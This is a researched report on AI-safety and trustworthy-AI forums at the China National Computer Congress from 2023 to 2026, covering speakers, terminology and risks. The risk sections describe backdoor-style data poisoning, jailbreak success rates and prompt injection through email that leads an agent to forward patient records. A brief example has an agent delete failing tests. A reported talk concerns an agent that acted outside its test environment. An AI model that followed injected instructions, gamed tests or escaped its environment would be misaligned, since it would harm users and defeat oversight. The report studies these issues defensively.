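# Forums on large-model safety and trustworthy AI at the China National Computer Congress since 2023

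## The congress, its forums and its vocabulary for AI safety

The China National Computer Congress (CNCC, 中国计算机大会) is the annual meeting of the China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main professional society for computing. It takes place over three or four days in October and moves between cities, including Shenyang in 2023, Harbin in 2025 and Chengdu in 2026. Most of its programme consists of forums, themed sessions that typically last half a day and have their own chairs and speakers. Since 2023, some forums have dealt with the security, robustness, trustworthiness and value alignment of large AI models.

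The China Computer Federation (CCF) was founded in 1962 and started the congress in 2003. It describes itself as independent, with 100,000 paying members, an elected board and no government funding. Much of its academic work runs through technical committees, one per field, which hold meetings, draft professional standards and train people. CCF's general profile gives the number of committees as 40, while its *Technical Committees* page gives 38.

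Under CCF's *中国计算机学会学术活动组织条例* (2018), its regulations on academic events, CCF owns the name, finances and intellectual property of any event it hosts alone, and bears the legal, political and economic responsibility. Its headquarters must approve every large event. Local universities do much of the practical work and also help shape the programme. Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the two co-organizers of CNCC2025, led 15 of the forums, according to the university's *Top scholars gathered to attend the international event* (2025).

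### How a forum comes about

The fullest public account of how forums are chosen is CCF's *CNCC2017技术论坛申请指南* (2017), a guide for people who wanted to run a forum at the 2017 congress. Later editions may well have changed its terms. Under the 2017 guide, anyone could apply by filling in a form with the topic, intended audience, expected turnout, preferred time slot and a list of possible speakers. The congress's programme committee accepted or rejected each proposal, and it could also set a topic itself and appoint someone to chair the forum. Applications closed on 15 June and answers went out by 25 June.

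A successful applicant became the forum's executive chair and had to settle the topic and format, write the description CCF used for publicity, find and invite the speakers, draw up the agenda, collect the speakers' material before the meeting, and moderate on the day. In return, the chair and speakers paid no registration fee, and the chair got 3,000 yuan for expenses.

A forum was largely its chair's creation, but the chair did not have full control over it. Speakers had to submit abstracts a month ahead, and the programme committee could ask for the full text of a talk. It could also veto a speaker, though it had to give its reasons. The programme and sponsorship committees placed speakers from sponsoring companies, and the chair could not refuse them. When CCF judged a forum afterwards, it counted the money the forum brought in, alongside the quality of the talks and the size of the audience.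 A forum's speaker list therefore doesn't show whether a company speaker was there because the chair wanted that person or because the company paid.

The 2017 format gave each speaker about 20 minutes and reserved at least an hour for discussion. CCF's *CNCC* (2024) announced a forum on brain-inspired computing at the 2024 congress, scheduled for 13:30 to 17:30. With an hour of discussion and a short break, those four hours would fit about eight talks of the 2017 length. The forum was the fifth in its series, and its chair, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, was also scheduled to speak. CCF published the programme five weeks before the event and noted that details might change. Announcements of this kind are good evidence of what the organizers planned but weaker evidence of what speakers said.

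CCF's *CNCC2020概要* (2020), an overview of that year's meeting, lists a forum committee with two chairs, one from Tsinghua University and one from the technology company Alibaba. In 2026 the committee still had a chair for the academic side, Cui Peng of Tsinghua.

The congress also has three plenary forums each year, which are organised differently from the other forums. At the CNCC2026 press conference, covered in 智东西's *2026中国计算机大会定了，12位院士演讲，腾讯阿里百度、小米京东都来了* (2026), programme committee chair Chen Xilin said the committee looks above all for a good convener with standing in the field and deep knowledge of it. CCF also announced a new volume of forum papers, due in electronic form in March or April 2027.

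### The size of the programme

CCF planned 30 forums for 2017, and by 2020 the number had passed 100. For 2023, Xinhua reported technical forums in more than 30 fields and an expected attendance of over 10,000 (*2023 China National Computer Congress to be held in Shenyang in October*, 2023). CNCC2025, held in Harbin from 22 to 25 October 2025, had 19 keynotes, three plenary forums and 154 thematic forums under nine themes. More than 12,000 people registered, and Harbin Institute of Technology put the live-stream audience at 4.85 million.

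CNCC2026 ran in Chengdu from 21 to 24 October 2026 with slightly fewer keynotes (17), the same number of plenary forums and more thematic forums (167, under eleven themes). Registrations came to over 11,000, as 杨 (2026), in *第二十三届中国计算机大会在成都开幕*, reported from the opening. For the first time CCF sorted the thematic forums into three levels, which 计 (2026), in *计算领域该往哪里走？*, set out before the meeting:

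- 24 tutorials, which teach the established knowledge of a field;
- 101 "frontier report" forums (前沿报告), where researchers present recent results;
- 42 debate forums (思辨论坛), where academics and business people argue about where a field should go.

The tutorials took place on 21 October, a day before the formal opening, according to *2026中国计算机大会在成都开幕* (李 and 王, 2026). Distinguishing tutorials from debates is useful when reading the programme, because a tutorial on attacks against language models and a debate on whether anyone can control them are very different events but can have similar titles.

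The thematic forums of 2026 had 789 speakers, or just under five each. If sessions still lasted about four hours, either speakers had much more than the 20 minutes allotted in 2017 or there was more time for discussion with the audience. Most speakers came from universities and research institutes. Only 92, fewer than one in eight, came from companies, although the 2017 guide had asked chairs to favour company engineers. They spoke at 63 forums, and company experts chaired 25.

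AI safety has had its own theme at the congress since at least 2025, when "AI security and governance" (AI安全与治理) was one of nine themes. The theme returned in 2026. Agents shared a theme with robotics in 2025, but the organizers gave them a separate one in 2026 because, as Cui told 智东西, both fields were growing so fast. A forum on agent safety could reasonably be listed under either agents or safety, so counting only the forums in the safety theme would give too low a total.

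### The basic terms and four failures

A large model (大模型) is a neural network that has been trained on a very large body of text, images or other data and can then serve as the basis for many tasks. The term covers both the language models behind chatbots and multimodal models, which handle images, sound or video as well as text. An agent (智能体) is a model that plans and acts, using software tools or a physical body such as a robot.

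People who worry about these systems also use the terms *anquan* (安全), trustworthiness (可信), robustness (鲁棒性) and value alignment (价值对齐). These terms overlap, and their differences are easier to see in particular failures than in definitions.

When a stranger sends a chatbot one odd request after another until it prints private telephone numbers from its training data, that is an ordinary security failure, because an attacker has obtained something worth protecting. The remedy is anything that blocks the attack or removes the data the attacker could steal.

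Suppose a student asks for sources on a point of history and the model cites an article, complete with journal and page numbers, that does not exist. No attacker is involved. This is a problem of trustworthiness, because the student relied on the answer without good grounds. Researchers usually count reliability, fairness, privacy, explainability and accountability as parts of trustworthiness, so it also covers the leaked telephone numbers, as a breach of privacy. Being right most of the time does not make a system trustworthy in this sense, because the people who rely on it also need some way to know when it is right.

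A model has a robustness problem if it answers a question correctly but gets it wrong when someone rewords it. Robustness can be defined fairly exactly as how well the model performs over *S*(*x*), the set of all variations on an input *x* that should get an equally good answer, such as rephrasings, spelling mistakes or slightly altered pixels in a photograph. The average over *S*(*x*) describes the performance ordinary users will see, while the minimum is what an attacker can get by searching for the worst case. The two can be far apart, so robustness matters both to people who study accidents and to people who study attacks.

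*AI Safety in China #4*, a late-2023 newsletter issue from the Beijing-based AI safety organization Concordia AI, describes an example of the second kind. A team under Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University altered images to fool models whose inner workings it could inspect, then tried the same images on four commercial chatbots whose workings it could not inspect. The attack worked 22% of the time on Google's Bard and 86% on Baidu's ERNIE Bot. The measurement method is still current, though the products tested are long out of date.

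In the last failure, a programmer tells an agent to get rid of all the failing tests in a piece of software, and the agent deletes the tests. There is no attacker, false statement or unusual wording. The agent followed the instruction literally, but the programmer wanted working software. Value alignment means making a model's behaviour fit human intentions and values, and this agent missed the intention. A model can also fulfil its user's intention but go against most people's values, as when it writes a convincing letter for a swindler to cheat pensioners. Greater capability doesn't help in either case, whereas a more competent model would have found a real article instead of inventing one.

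Alignment was already an established term in China by autumn 2023. Concordia AI recorded two large surveys of alignment led by senior Chinese researchers. One of them, from Xiong Deyi's group at Tianjin University, divided the field into "outer" alignment (whether the goal used in training captures what people want) and "inner" alignment (whether the model adopts that goal). In the same weeks, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance started a project with the English name "Deep Alignment". Its Chinese name translates as "AI Value Alignment Partnership Plan".

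Real incidents often fall under several of these headings at once. A jailbreak, for example, is an input that gets a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. It involves alignment, because alignment work produces the refusal; robustness, because a clever wording defeats the refusal; and security, because the person who typed the wording is an attacker.

### Why 安全 in a title settles so little

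English has separate words for safety, meaning that a system does no harm, and security, meaning that it withstands attackers. Chinese uses 安全 (*anquan*) for both. Readers can tell which is meant from the accompanying words in 食品安全 (food safety) and 国家安全 (national security), but 大模型安全 ("large-model *anquan*") can mean either.

Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security". During CNCC2025, Harbin Institute of Technology and its partners released a report on AI agents. Its title is *Development and Safety of Intelligent Agents* on one of the university's English news pages and *Agent Development and Security* on another. The title of a companion report on content generated by large models includes "Security" on the second page but neither word on the first. An English-speaking reader could easily mistake the two reports for four and think the two on agents dealt with different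 problems. Concordia AI avoids the choice by writing "safety/security" where the context allows both readings.

Sometimes both readings are correct. A plenary forum at CNCC2026 was titled 智能体的安全挑战, "the *anquan* challenges of agents". According to 杨, its speakers discussed how to authenticate an agent's identity, which is a classic security question, and the risk that companies lose control of agents they have adopted on a large scale, which can happen without an attacker. They also covered liability, testing and network architecture. Classifying a forum therefore requires its abstracts or an account of its talks, and a forum for which only the title survives should be classified as "unknown".

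### The policy setting

Chinese regulators use 安全 in a third sense, to mean that what a model says is acceptable. The government's interim rules for generative AI services took effect in August 2023, and that October the national committee for information security standards, TC260, published a draft on "basic security requirements" for such services. According to Concordia AI's summary, the draft listed 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, breaches of commercial rules, infringement of other people's rights, and failings specific to certain kinds of service. Providers would have to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find 96% of them acceptable, then put 1,000 test questions to the model and get acceptable answers to 90%. TC260 issued the final version in February 2024. Very little of the draft concerned a model escaping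 its operators' control, although China's Global AI Governance Initiative, also from October 2023, did call for AI to stay under human control. Official language has since become more direct. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" (失控) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, called this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She was not convinced that China's leaders use the term as alignment researchers do. "Controllability" (可控) has long been a stock term of Chinese AI policy, and it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

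## The forums from 2023 to 2026: titles, organizers and speakers

There is good evidence that the plenary forum 智能体的安全挑战 ("The *anquan* challenges of agents") took place in Chengdu on 22 October 2026 and dealt with the safety of large models. No other forum between 2023 and 2026 has good evidence on both points. Smaller forums on agent safety and AI governance met the same afternoon, and AI safety also had its own theme in 2025, but no titles or speaker lists for those forums have been found. No evidence has been found of a qualifying forum in 2023 or 2024.

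### Which forums count

A forum counts if its title or abstract concerns the security, robustness, trustworthiness or alignment of large models or of agents, since the agents in question run on large models. Forums on using AI for cybersecurity do not count. For example, a forum about malicious emails that hijack a language model would be included, but not one about using a language model to detect malicious emails.

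Trustworthiness is difficult to apply as a criterion because it includes reliability, and almost every forum on large models is about making them do something more reliably. If the rule counted all of these forums, it would exclude hardly any. A forum therefore has to treat the model's failures as its subject, not just aim to reduce them. Two forums from 2024 show the difference.

### 2023: Shenyang

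Xinhua's report on CNCC2023 came out before the October meeting, so even its figures for forums and attendance describe a plan.

Concordia AI's newsletters #4 and #5 cover late September to November 2023 and do not mention the congress. They included other Chinese alignment work from the same period, so the editors might well have noticed a prominent forum on alignment. But the editors follow papers, policy and public statements across the whole country and could easily have missed a half-day session, so the omission is only weak evidence that Shenyang had no such forum.

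### 2024: Hengdian

CNCC2024 was scheduled for 24 to 26 October in Hengdian, a town in Zhejiang province, with 138 thematic forums. Ant Group, the company behind Alipay, publicized two of them through its technology account, AntTech. One covered large models and the other covered confidential computing, which processes data inside protected hardware so that even the machine's operator can't read it.

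Details of both forums come from AntTech's *AI Large Model Technology Exploration and Application Forum (CNCC2024)* and *CNCC2024 Confidential Computing Forum*, in English versions condensed by the website BestHub. These versions give no Chinese titles and contain mistakes. The second places its forum in Hangzhou in one sentence and the congress in Hengdian in another, and it mentions six technical talks but lists five. Both are advance notices, so the table shows who was due to speak.

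| Forum | Speaker | Affiliation | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large models | Zhang Zhiqiang | Ant Group | Knowledge-Enhanced LLMs and Knowledge Governance |
| Large models | Chen Huajun | Zhejiang University | Research Paradigm Shift Driven by Large Models |
| Large models | Cheng Xianzhong | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Data Infrastructure and Broad-Spectrum Association Analysis |
| Large models | Shi Bin | Xi'an Jiaotong University | Vertical-Domain Reasoning Enhancement for Large Models |
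| Large models | Li Chongxuan | Renmin University | Advances in Diffusion Models |
| Large models | Chen Jingdong | Ant Group | Ant's Multimodal Large Model Progress and Outlook |
| Large models | Wang Jian | Ant Group | Alipay Medical Large Model Technology and Applications |
| Confidential computing | Feng Dengguo | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Opening remarks |
| Confidential computing | Wei Tao | Ant Group | Security Analysis of Confidential Computing from the NbSP Paradigm |
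| Confidential computing | Zhang Yao | ByteDance | From Application Platform to Trusted Cloud Foundations: The Jeddak Data Security Sandbox |
| Confidential computing | Zhang Yinqian | Southern University of Science and Technology | Ciphertext Side-Channel Vulnerabilities: Exploitation, Detection, and Repair |
| Confidential computing | Qin Yu | Institute of Software, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Collaborative Trust Technology for Confidential Computing based on TEE and TPM |
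| Confidential computing | Zhu Hui | Xidian University | Exploring Cryptographic Applications for Trusted Execution Environments |

Ant Group organized the large-model forum together with Zhejiang University, Xi'an Jiaotong University, Renmin University and others. It started from three weaknesses of large models: too little specialist knowledge, difficulty with complex decisions and poor collaborative dialogue. The discussion questions were therefore how a model can acquire an expert's knowledge, how it can imitate the way experts reason when they make professional decisions, and how it can move from general language processing to interpreting specialist material.

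All of these talks are about capability, so the forum does not qualify, though two come closer to safety than the rest. Zhang Zhiqiang planned to cover ways of building symbolic knowledge into a model, and the notice lists "model alignment" as one of the places to do it, alongside pre-training and prompting. Alignment here probably just means a stage of training. Wang Jian's talk was about a medical model, where a wrong answer can injure someone. But according to AntTech, the talk was to cover the model's training material and its GPT-4-level performance. AntTech does not mention how a doctor or patient would know when to distrust the model.

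The confidential-computing forum, the second in its series, was titled "How Will Confidential Computing Evolve?" and was scheduled for 13:30 to 17:30 on 26 October. Zhang Fengwei was to moderate a panel of academics and people from industry, but the notice doesn't name the panelists or list any questions beyond the one in the title.

This forum was about security, but it does not qualify because only one of its five technical talks mentioned large models. Zhang Yao's talk described a ByteDance system that can run them, but treated them only as a workload. The other four talks would have needed little change if the hardware had been running other software. Protected hardware can stop a thief from copying a model or reading what its users type, so a forum devoted to protecting large models in this way would qualify.

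That leaves 2024 without a documented forum on large-model safety. But two notices, both from the same company, are far too few to conclude that none of the 138 forums covered the subject.

### 2025: Harbin

The sources for CNCC2025 document the total numbers of talks and forums well but give a poor record of individual forums. A week before the congress opened under the slogan "Digital and Intelligent Empowerment, Infinite Possibilities", Harbin Engineering University's *Preview* (2025) announced the same totals that Harbin Institute of Technology reported afterwards. The overall plan seems to have been followed, though we can't tell from matching totals whether a particular speaker attended.

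Most of the missing forums were probably under the theme "AI security and governance", which would have had about 17 forums if the organizers had divided the 154 thematic forums evenly among the nine themes. The real number could be quite different, and some of those forums may have been about using AI to defend networks, which the rule excludes.

It is also hard to tell who organized each forum. Harbin Institute of Technology said on one of its news pages that it chaired the plenary forums and organized more than 40 smaller ones, but on another that it led 15. Both figures can be right if the larger one includes forums that the university only helped organize. A university's name on a forum may therefore be weak evidence of who chose its subject.

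### 2026: Chengdu

Of the four congresses, only CNCC2026 has reports of what people said about the safety of large models. The plenary forum on agents followed the opening ceremony and the first keynotes on 22 October. 杨 listed its five topics as authentication and liability, network architecture, safety testing, rebuilding the security system, and loss of control in companies.

Chen Xilin, who chaired the programme committee, explained the choice of subject at the press conference on 10 October. Chen said that the three plenary forums of 2026 shared the keyword "era" (时代), and that the one on agents was about how people can use AI well and without worry. The other two dealt with what to study and do in the age of AI, and with the future of the software industry. 智东西 lists Ren Kui, Huang Gang and Wen Jirong as the three conveners but does not match them to their forums. Ren runs a data security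 laboratory, so Ren is the likely convener of the forum on agents.

The best source for the speakers is 李 (2026), *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*, a newspaper article from a week later that reports what six people at the congress said about agent safety. 李 does not say which session they spoke in. The table compares their subjects with the plenary forum's topics.

| Speaker | Post | Subject, according to 李 | Matching topic in 杨 |
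|---|---|---|---|
| Ren Kui (任奎) | Executive deputy director, State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security, Zhejiang University | Where agents are vulnerable | None; probably the convener |
| Xu Ke (徐恪) | Chair professor, Tsinghua University | An agent that acted outside its test environment | No clear match |
| Wei Tao (韦韬) | Vice president and chief technology security officer, Ant Group | How easily agents are misled, and the limits of traditional security | Rebuilding the security system |
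| Xiao Yajun (肖亚军) | Deputy head of cybersecurity and privacy protection, Huawei | Keeping agents within set limits | Loss of control in companies |
| Hu Xia (胡侠) | Leading scientist, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Risks inside the agent and risks from its misuse | No clear match |
| Yu Rui (于锐) | Researcher, First Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security | Digital identity and legal responsibility | Authentication and liability |

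Three of the six match a topic well, and Yu matches one almost exactly. If Ren was the convener, there were also five speakers left for the five topics. So these six were probably all or most of the forum's line-up, though some may have spoken at one of the thematic forums on agent safety instead. Neither reporter gives the talk titles or discussion questions.

李 also describes four limits on what an AI should be allowed to do on its own authority. A speaker not named in the article presented them, apparently in a keynote (大会报告), so they don't belong to the record of the forums.

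The thematic forums are much less well documented. 杨 mentions sessions on agent safety and on AI safety governance that afternoon, but gives no titles, chairs or speakers. *CNCC2026*, a collection of announcements on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, includes some advance notices for other forums. One is for a forum that the company 圆木智能 helped to launch, but it is about deploying industrial agents, so it falls outside the subject of this report.

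The forum 大模型的数理基础 ("The mathematical foundations of large models"), which was to feature Xu Zongben, Wang Liwei, Li Jian and others, is a borderline case. According to the notice of 21 September, it was to address why large models work and where they fail. A theory that predicted where they fail would be very useful for robustness. But most of the subjects listed are general theory, such as symmetry, compression and algebraic geometry, and only the last, "risk information boundaries" (风险信息边界), sounds like safety. On the notice alone, the forum falls just outside the rule, though abstracts of the talks could change that.

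### Speakers, employers and titles compared

Of the six people in 李's article, two work at universities, two at companies, one at an AI laboratory and one at a research institute of the police ministry. The companies' one-third share is high compared with the thematic forums of 2026, where they supplied fewer than one in eight speakers. But that share comes from a single forum, and its line-up is inferred.

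Companies supplied three of the seven speakers at one 2024 forum and two of the six at the other. These figures should carry little weight as evidence of how commercial the congress is, because Ant Group had speakers at both forums and publicized both. Companies have little reason to advertise forums they take no part in, so their notices will make the congress look more commercial than it is.

Two names from the 2024 programme recur in 2026. Wei Tao was due to speak on confidential computing in 2024 and spoke on agents in 2026. Feng Dengguo was due to open the same 2024 forum and chaired the whole congress in 2026. Wei's move from protected hardware to agents fits the 2026 group, in which Ren and Xiao also hold security posts. Wei introduced one remark as the view of people who work in security. Of the six, only Hu has a post at an AI laboratory. At the 2026 forum, *anquan* seems to have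 meant security more than safety, although the speakers also discussed agents that do damage without any attacker.

In 2026 the organizers gave agents a theme of their own and chose agent safety for one of only three plenary forums, which suggests a shift from models to agents. The titles are weaker evidence. The 2024 large-model forum was not about safety, so the 2026 agent forum is the only qualifying title of the two, and a single title can't show a trend. Large models also still appeared in the 2026 titles, in a forum on their mathematical foundations.

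## The risks and research directions raised at the forums

Speakers at CNCC have discussed security, trustworthiness and loss of control. No documented talk covers robustness or value alignment, but the records are so sparse that speakers may well have addressed both.

### Security, from training data to an agent's tools

In 2026 Ren Kui and Wei Tao spoke about the vulnerabilities of agents. The 2024 forum on confidential computing addressed the narrower problem of protecting data while a computer is using it.

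These risks arise at different stages of a model's development and use. A hospital, for example, could face them when it adopts an existing language model, when it trains the model further on patient records, and when it uses the model to answer patients' questions and manage appointments.

The first risk is data poisoning. Much training text comes from the open web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can plant text that trains the model to behave in unwanted ways. If only a rare phrase triggers the unwanted behavior, the model will act normally in every test that omits the phrase. Developers can filter their data and track its origin, but they can't read all of it. No documented CNCC talk dealt with poisoning.

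Training on patient records also risks data leakage, because models memorize some of their training data. *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, a 2023 paper by Yi and Xie from Microsoft Research Asia, lists addresses, telephone numbers and chat logs among the data a model may leak.

The 2024 forum addressed the risk that data can leak from the machine running a model as well as from the model's answers. Protected hardware prevents the machine's operator from accessing the data. According to AntTech's published abstracts, Zhang Yao's Jeddak system also lets customers verify how it handles their data.

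Protected hardware also has weaknesses. Zhang Yinqian's talk was about chips that encrypt memory deterministically, which means the same data in the same place always produces the same ciphertext. A dishonest operator can't read the ciphertext but can see when a value returns to an earlier state, and can sometimes infer secrets from the pattern. Zhang planned to cover how to detect programs with this weakness automatically and repair them with compiler tools. Zhu Hui of Xidian University proposed adding cryptography to the hardware, including homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted. None of these measures stops the model from revealing a patient's record in an answer, because the hardware handles the answer like any other legitimate output.

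Once the hospital opens the model to the public, users can try to jailbreak it. Safety training makes harmful answers less likely but usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so a request unlike those in training may still succeed. *Jailbreak Attack and Defense of Large Language Models* ranks jailbreaks among the most serious threats to large models, partly because they can cause the provider to violate safety regulations.

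No documented CNCC talk was specifically about jailbreaks, but a test from outside the congress gives an idea of how well defences worked in mid-2026. *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布* (沈, 2026) reports that a Chinese data company and Shanghai University of Finance and Economics put 313 high-risk questions about science and technology to 38 Chinese and foreign models. Plain harmful requests succeeded 7.6% of the time, and disguised ones between 26.5% and 53.8%, depending on the disguise. Against the most effective disguise, 21 of the 38 models refused fewer than half of the requests. Many models seem to have learned what harmful requests usually look like better than what makes them harmful. The testers recommended building safety into the model's behaviour instead of relying on keyword filters, and testing repeatedly because attacks and models change quickly.

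The risk grows when the hospital turns the model into an agent by connecting it to email and the appointment calendar. An attacker can then send an email containing an instruction to forward a patient's records, and the agent may follow it. This is called prompt injection. In *Prompt Injection Defense by Structured Queries and Secure Alignment*, a university seminar talk unconnected with CNCC, 陈 (2024) traced the attack to two causes. The model receives instructions and outside data as one undivided text, and it has been trained to follow instructions wherever they appear in that text. Structured queries address the first cause by putting instructions and data in separate channels. Secure alignment addresses the second by training the model to prefer a response to the user's instruction over a response to the injected one.

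A careful hospital would still assume that some attacks will succeed. A successful injection does much less damage if the hospital's agent can read the calendar but can't email outside addresses. Xiao Yajun's 2026 talk was about limits of this general kind. Yu Rui's was about digital identity, which can help investigators trace an action to a particular agent and the person responsible for it.

If the agent controls a robot or a car, an attack can injure people directly. Separately from CNCC, CCF held a seminar in its Xiuhu series (秀湖会议) on the safety of embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts through a physical body. *具身智能安全* (陆, 黄 and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the discussion among more than 20 experts from universities and companies. They thought attacks could target the hardware, software, algorithms and data, putting both physical safety and privacy at risk. They reached preliminary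 agreement on what the safety of embodied AI covers and how to protect and govern such systems. CNCC2025 had a plenary forum on embodied intelligence, which Zhang Weinan of Harbin Institute of Technology co-chaired, but there is no public account of whether its speakers discussed safety.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), in *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, described defences in general as at an exploratory stage and considered AI systems harder to test than traditional networks and databases.

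### Robustness and repeated attempts

The 2026 forum on mathematical foundations planned a discussion of where models fail, which was the closest CNCC came to a talk on robustness.

Outside the congress, *A Trusted Evaluation System for Safe Deployment of Large Language Models* describes more than a million automated queries to models including ChatGPT, LLaMA and OPT. Small mistakes of the kind users inevitably make could produce unexpected answers, and models often responded inconsistently to questions with similar meanings. Those models are now outdated, but another finding still matters for test design. ChatGPT could correctly answer even severely corrupted questions, which suggests that it had memorized them. A test that a model has memorized can't measure robustness, so the paper proposes a metric for judging whether a dataset is still suitable for evaluation.

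Even a good test can mislead if it reports only an average. Suppose each attempt to get a harmful answer succeeds 2% of the time, independently of the others. All 100 attempts fail with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

An attacker who succeeds on 2% of attempts needs 35 attempts for a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. To keep the risk over 100 attempts below 1%, the developer would have to cut the success rate per attempt to about 0.01%. The same arithmetic applies to accidents. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, with independent errors, will complete a 100-step task without a mistake 13% of the time.

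Real attempts are rarely independent. The 2% might come from a test of 100 questions in which the model always answers two harmfully and always refuses the other 98. Someone who picks one of these questions at random and asks it 100 times then has a 2% chance of succeeding, while someone who asks every question once is certain to succeed. Likewise, the 7.6% that 沈 reported is an average over many models and questions, so putting it into the formula can't reliably give the risk for any one of them.

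Attackers also learn from failed attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed, though a provider can reduce their chances by blocking suspicious accounts. A more informative test would let the attacker adapt between attempts and would report how many questions yield a harmful answer after one, ten and a hundred attempts.

### Trustworthiness and invented facts

In 2024 Chen Huajun of Zhejiang University spoke on knowledge enhancement and governance for large models, and Chen Enhong of the University of Science and Technology of China spoke on scientific research, according to AntTech's *Highlights of AI Large‑Model Sessions at CNCC 2024*. AntTech's advance notice had listed Zhang Zhiqiang of Ant Group for the first talk and Chen Huajun for the second. The later account is better evidence of who spoke because it was written after the event, though someone may have confused the two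 Chens.

Chen Huajun spoke about knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things, such as "aspirin interacts with warfarin". Chen described how these graphs can add to a model's knowledge, detect invented facts, help edit outdated or toxic information, and protect copyright and privacy. The talk therefore had more to do with trustworthiness than the advance notice suggested.

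A language model invents facts because it builds sentences out of likely words, and a likely sentence can be false. Yi and Xie point out that a model assigns some probability to false statements, and that random sampling will sometimes select one. Training data can also be incomplete or out of date, so a model asked to name the British prime minister may be wrong even if it repeats its training data accurately.

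The usual remedy is to tie answers to an outside source. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), one of the methods in the 2024 notice, the system first searches a document collection or knowledge graph and gives the model the results along with the question. The hospital's model would look up the interaction between aspirin and warfarin instead of relying on memory, and a pharmacist could check the source. The system can also check a finished answer by splitting it into claims and looking up each one in a knowledge graph. A claim that contradicts the graph is probably wrong. If a claim is missing from the graph, the model may have invented it, or the graph may be incomplete.

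Retrieval can also fail, because the search may find the wrong document or the model may misread the right one. It also brings outside text into the model's input, which can carry prompt injections. Editing a model is harder than changing an entry in a knowledge graph, because the model's knowledge is spread across many parameters. An edit that corrects the name of a country's president may leave the old answer about the president's spouse.

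By 2026 researchers were also using retrieval to check models. For the test that 沈 reported, they assembled 94,108 items of scientific literature and 34,452 encyclopedia entries to help judge whether answers were accurate. They rated 80.5% of the answers as fairly reliable, but 55.1% of all the answers combined high reliability with a high risk of misuse. Better factual accuracy can make a successful jailbreak more harmful, because an accurate answer to a dangerous request is worse than an invented one.

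### Value alignment and the question of whose values

This report has no CNCC talk on value alignment to draw on, but the paper by Yi and Xie provides useful historical background. It appeared in the *Journal of Computer Research and Development* in September 2023, a month before that year's congress.

The main alignment method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first write good answers for the model to imitate. They then rank several answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. If *x* is the question, *y*₁ the answer people preferred and *y*₂ the one they rejected, training the reward model means minimizing

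−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)),

where *r* is the score and σ turns the difference between scores into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer is two points ahead, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. In the last stage, training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that imitated people's answers. Without the penalty, training could favour strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate.

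RLHF trains models to give answers that people rate highly, and people sometimes prefer flattery to the truth. Yi and Xie also noted that a model may give the approved answer to a direct moral question and then violate the same principle in an ordinary writing task. They therefore wanted tests to cover models' behaviour as well as their stated moral judgements.

RLHF uses the preferences of the people who rank the answers and those who write the rankers' instructions, a problem the paper calls the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Official ethical principles would be hard to use instead. By 2023, countries including China and the United States had issued more than 80 sets of guidelines, but Yi and Xie found some too vague to guide engineers and others limited to technical matters such as privacy. Principles such as transparency and security could also conflict, since a fully transparent system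 is easier to attack.

They proposed choosing principles with a test adapted from Immanuel Kant. A rule qualifies if people could want every AI system to follow it in all circumstances, and if it makes AI treat people as ends and not as means. They argued that honesty passes because people would stop trusting AI systems that were free to lie, and eventually abandon them. To make the test measurable, they would estimate, for each model and task, the probability *P*₁ that adopting the rule would have catastrophic results and the probability *P*₂ that it would violate most people's will. They would then add up *P*₁ × *P*₂ across models and tasks and accept rules with a total close to zero.

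Multiplying the two probabilities is a mistake, because a rule that is certain to violate most people's will still gets a perfect score if it has no chance of causing a catastrophe. Using the larger of the two probabilities would fix this, but the method would still rely on majority opinion, which gives little protection to the minority cultures that the paper criticizes current methods for leaving out.

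Yi and Xie also gave ten models a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which analyses morality in terms of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The newer models with alignment training scored high on care and fairness, but they scored lower than LLaMA, which had no such training, on loyalty, authority and sanctity. Yi and Xie concluded that the models did not fully match human moral foundations. But they acknowledged that people disagree about how much authority and sanctity matter, so a low score doesn't show that a model is misaligned. The method was also weak because they recorded a roughly neutral answer when a closed model refused to answer, and they warned that the results might not be robust.

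Their larger proposal, "equilibrium alignment", draws on John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit. A model would start from universal principles and learn local norms from its users, and the principles would keep it from adopting the users' prejudices. They had not tested this framework in an experiment, and someone would still have to choose the principles.

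*Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a later survey from Peking University, lists ethicality as one of four goals of alignment, alongside robustness, interpretability and controllability. It separates "forward" alignment, which means training a system to be aligned, from "backward" alignment, which means checking the result and governing its use. People who disagree about a model's values can still agree that someone should be able to inspect and correct it. Checking remains necessary in any case because RLHF can't remove harmful behaviour completely, as Yi and Xie noted in 2023, citing earlier theoretical work. The high success rates of disguised requests in the 2026 test are consistent with that finding.

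### Loss of control, deception and catastrophic misuse

The 2026 plenary forum on agents addressed loss of control in companies, as 杨 reported. This can be as much a management problem as a technical one if a company gives thousands of agents overlapping permissions and nobody knows what they are all doing. Xu Ke's talk at the same congress was about an agent that had acted outside its test environment.

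Hu Xia distinguished risks inside the agent from risks of misuse, and the two need different remedies. Identity checks can keep a criminal from using the hospital's agent, but they don't stop an agent with legitimate access from pursuing the wrong goal.

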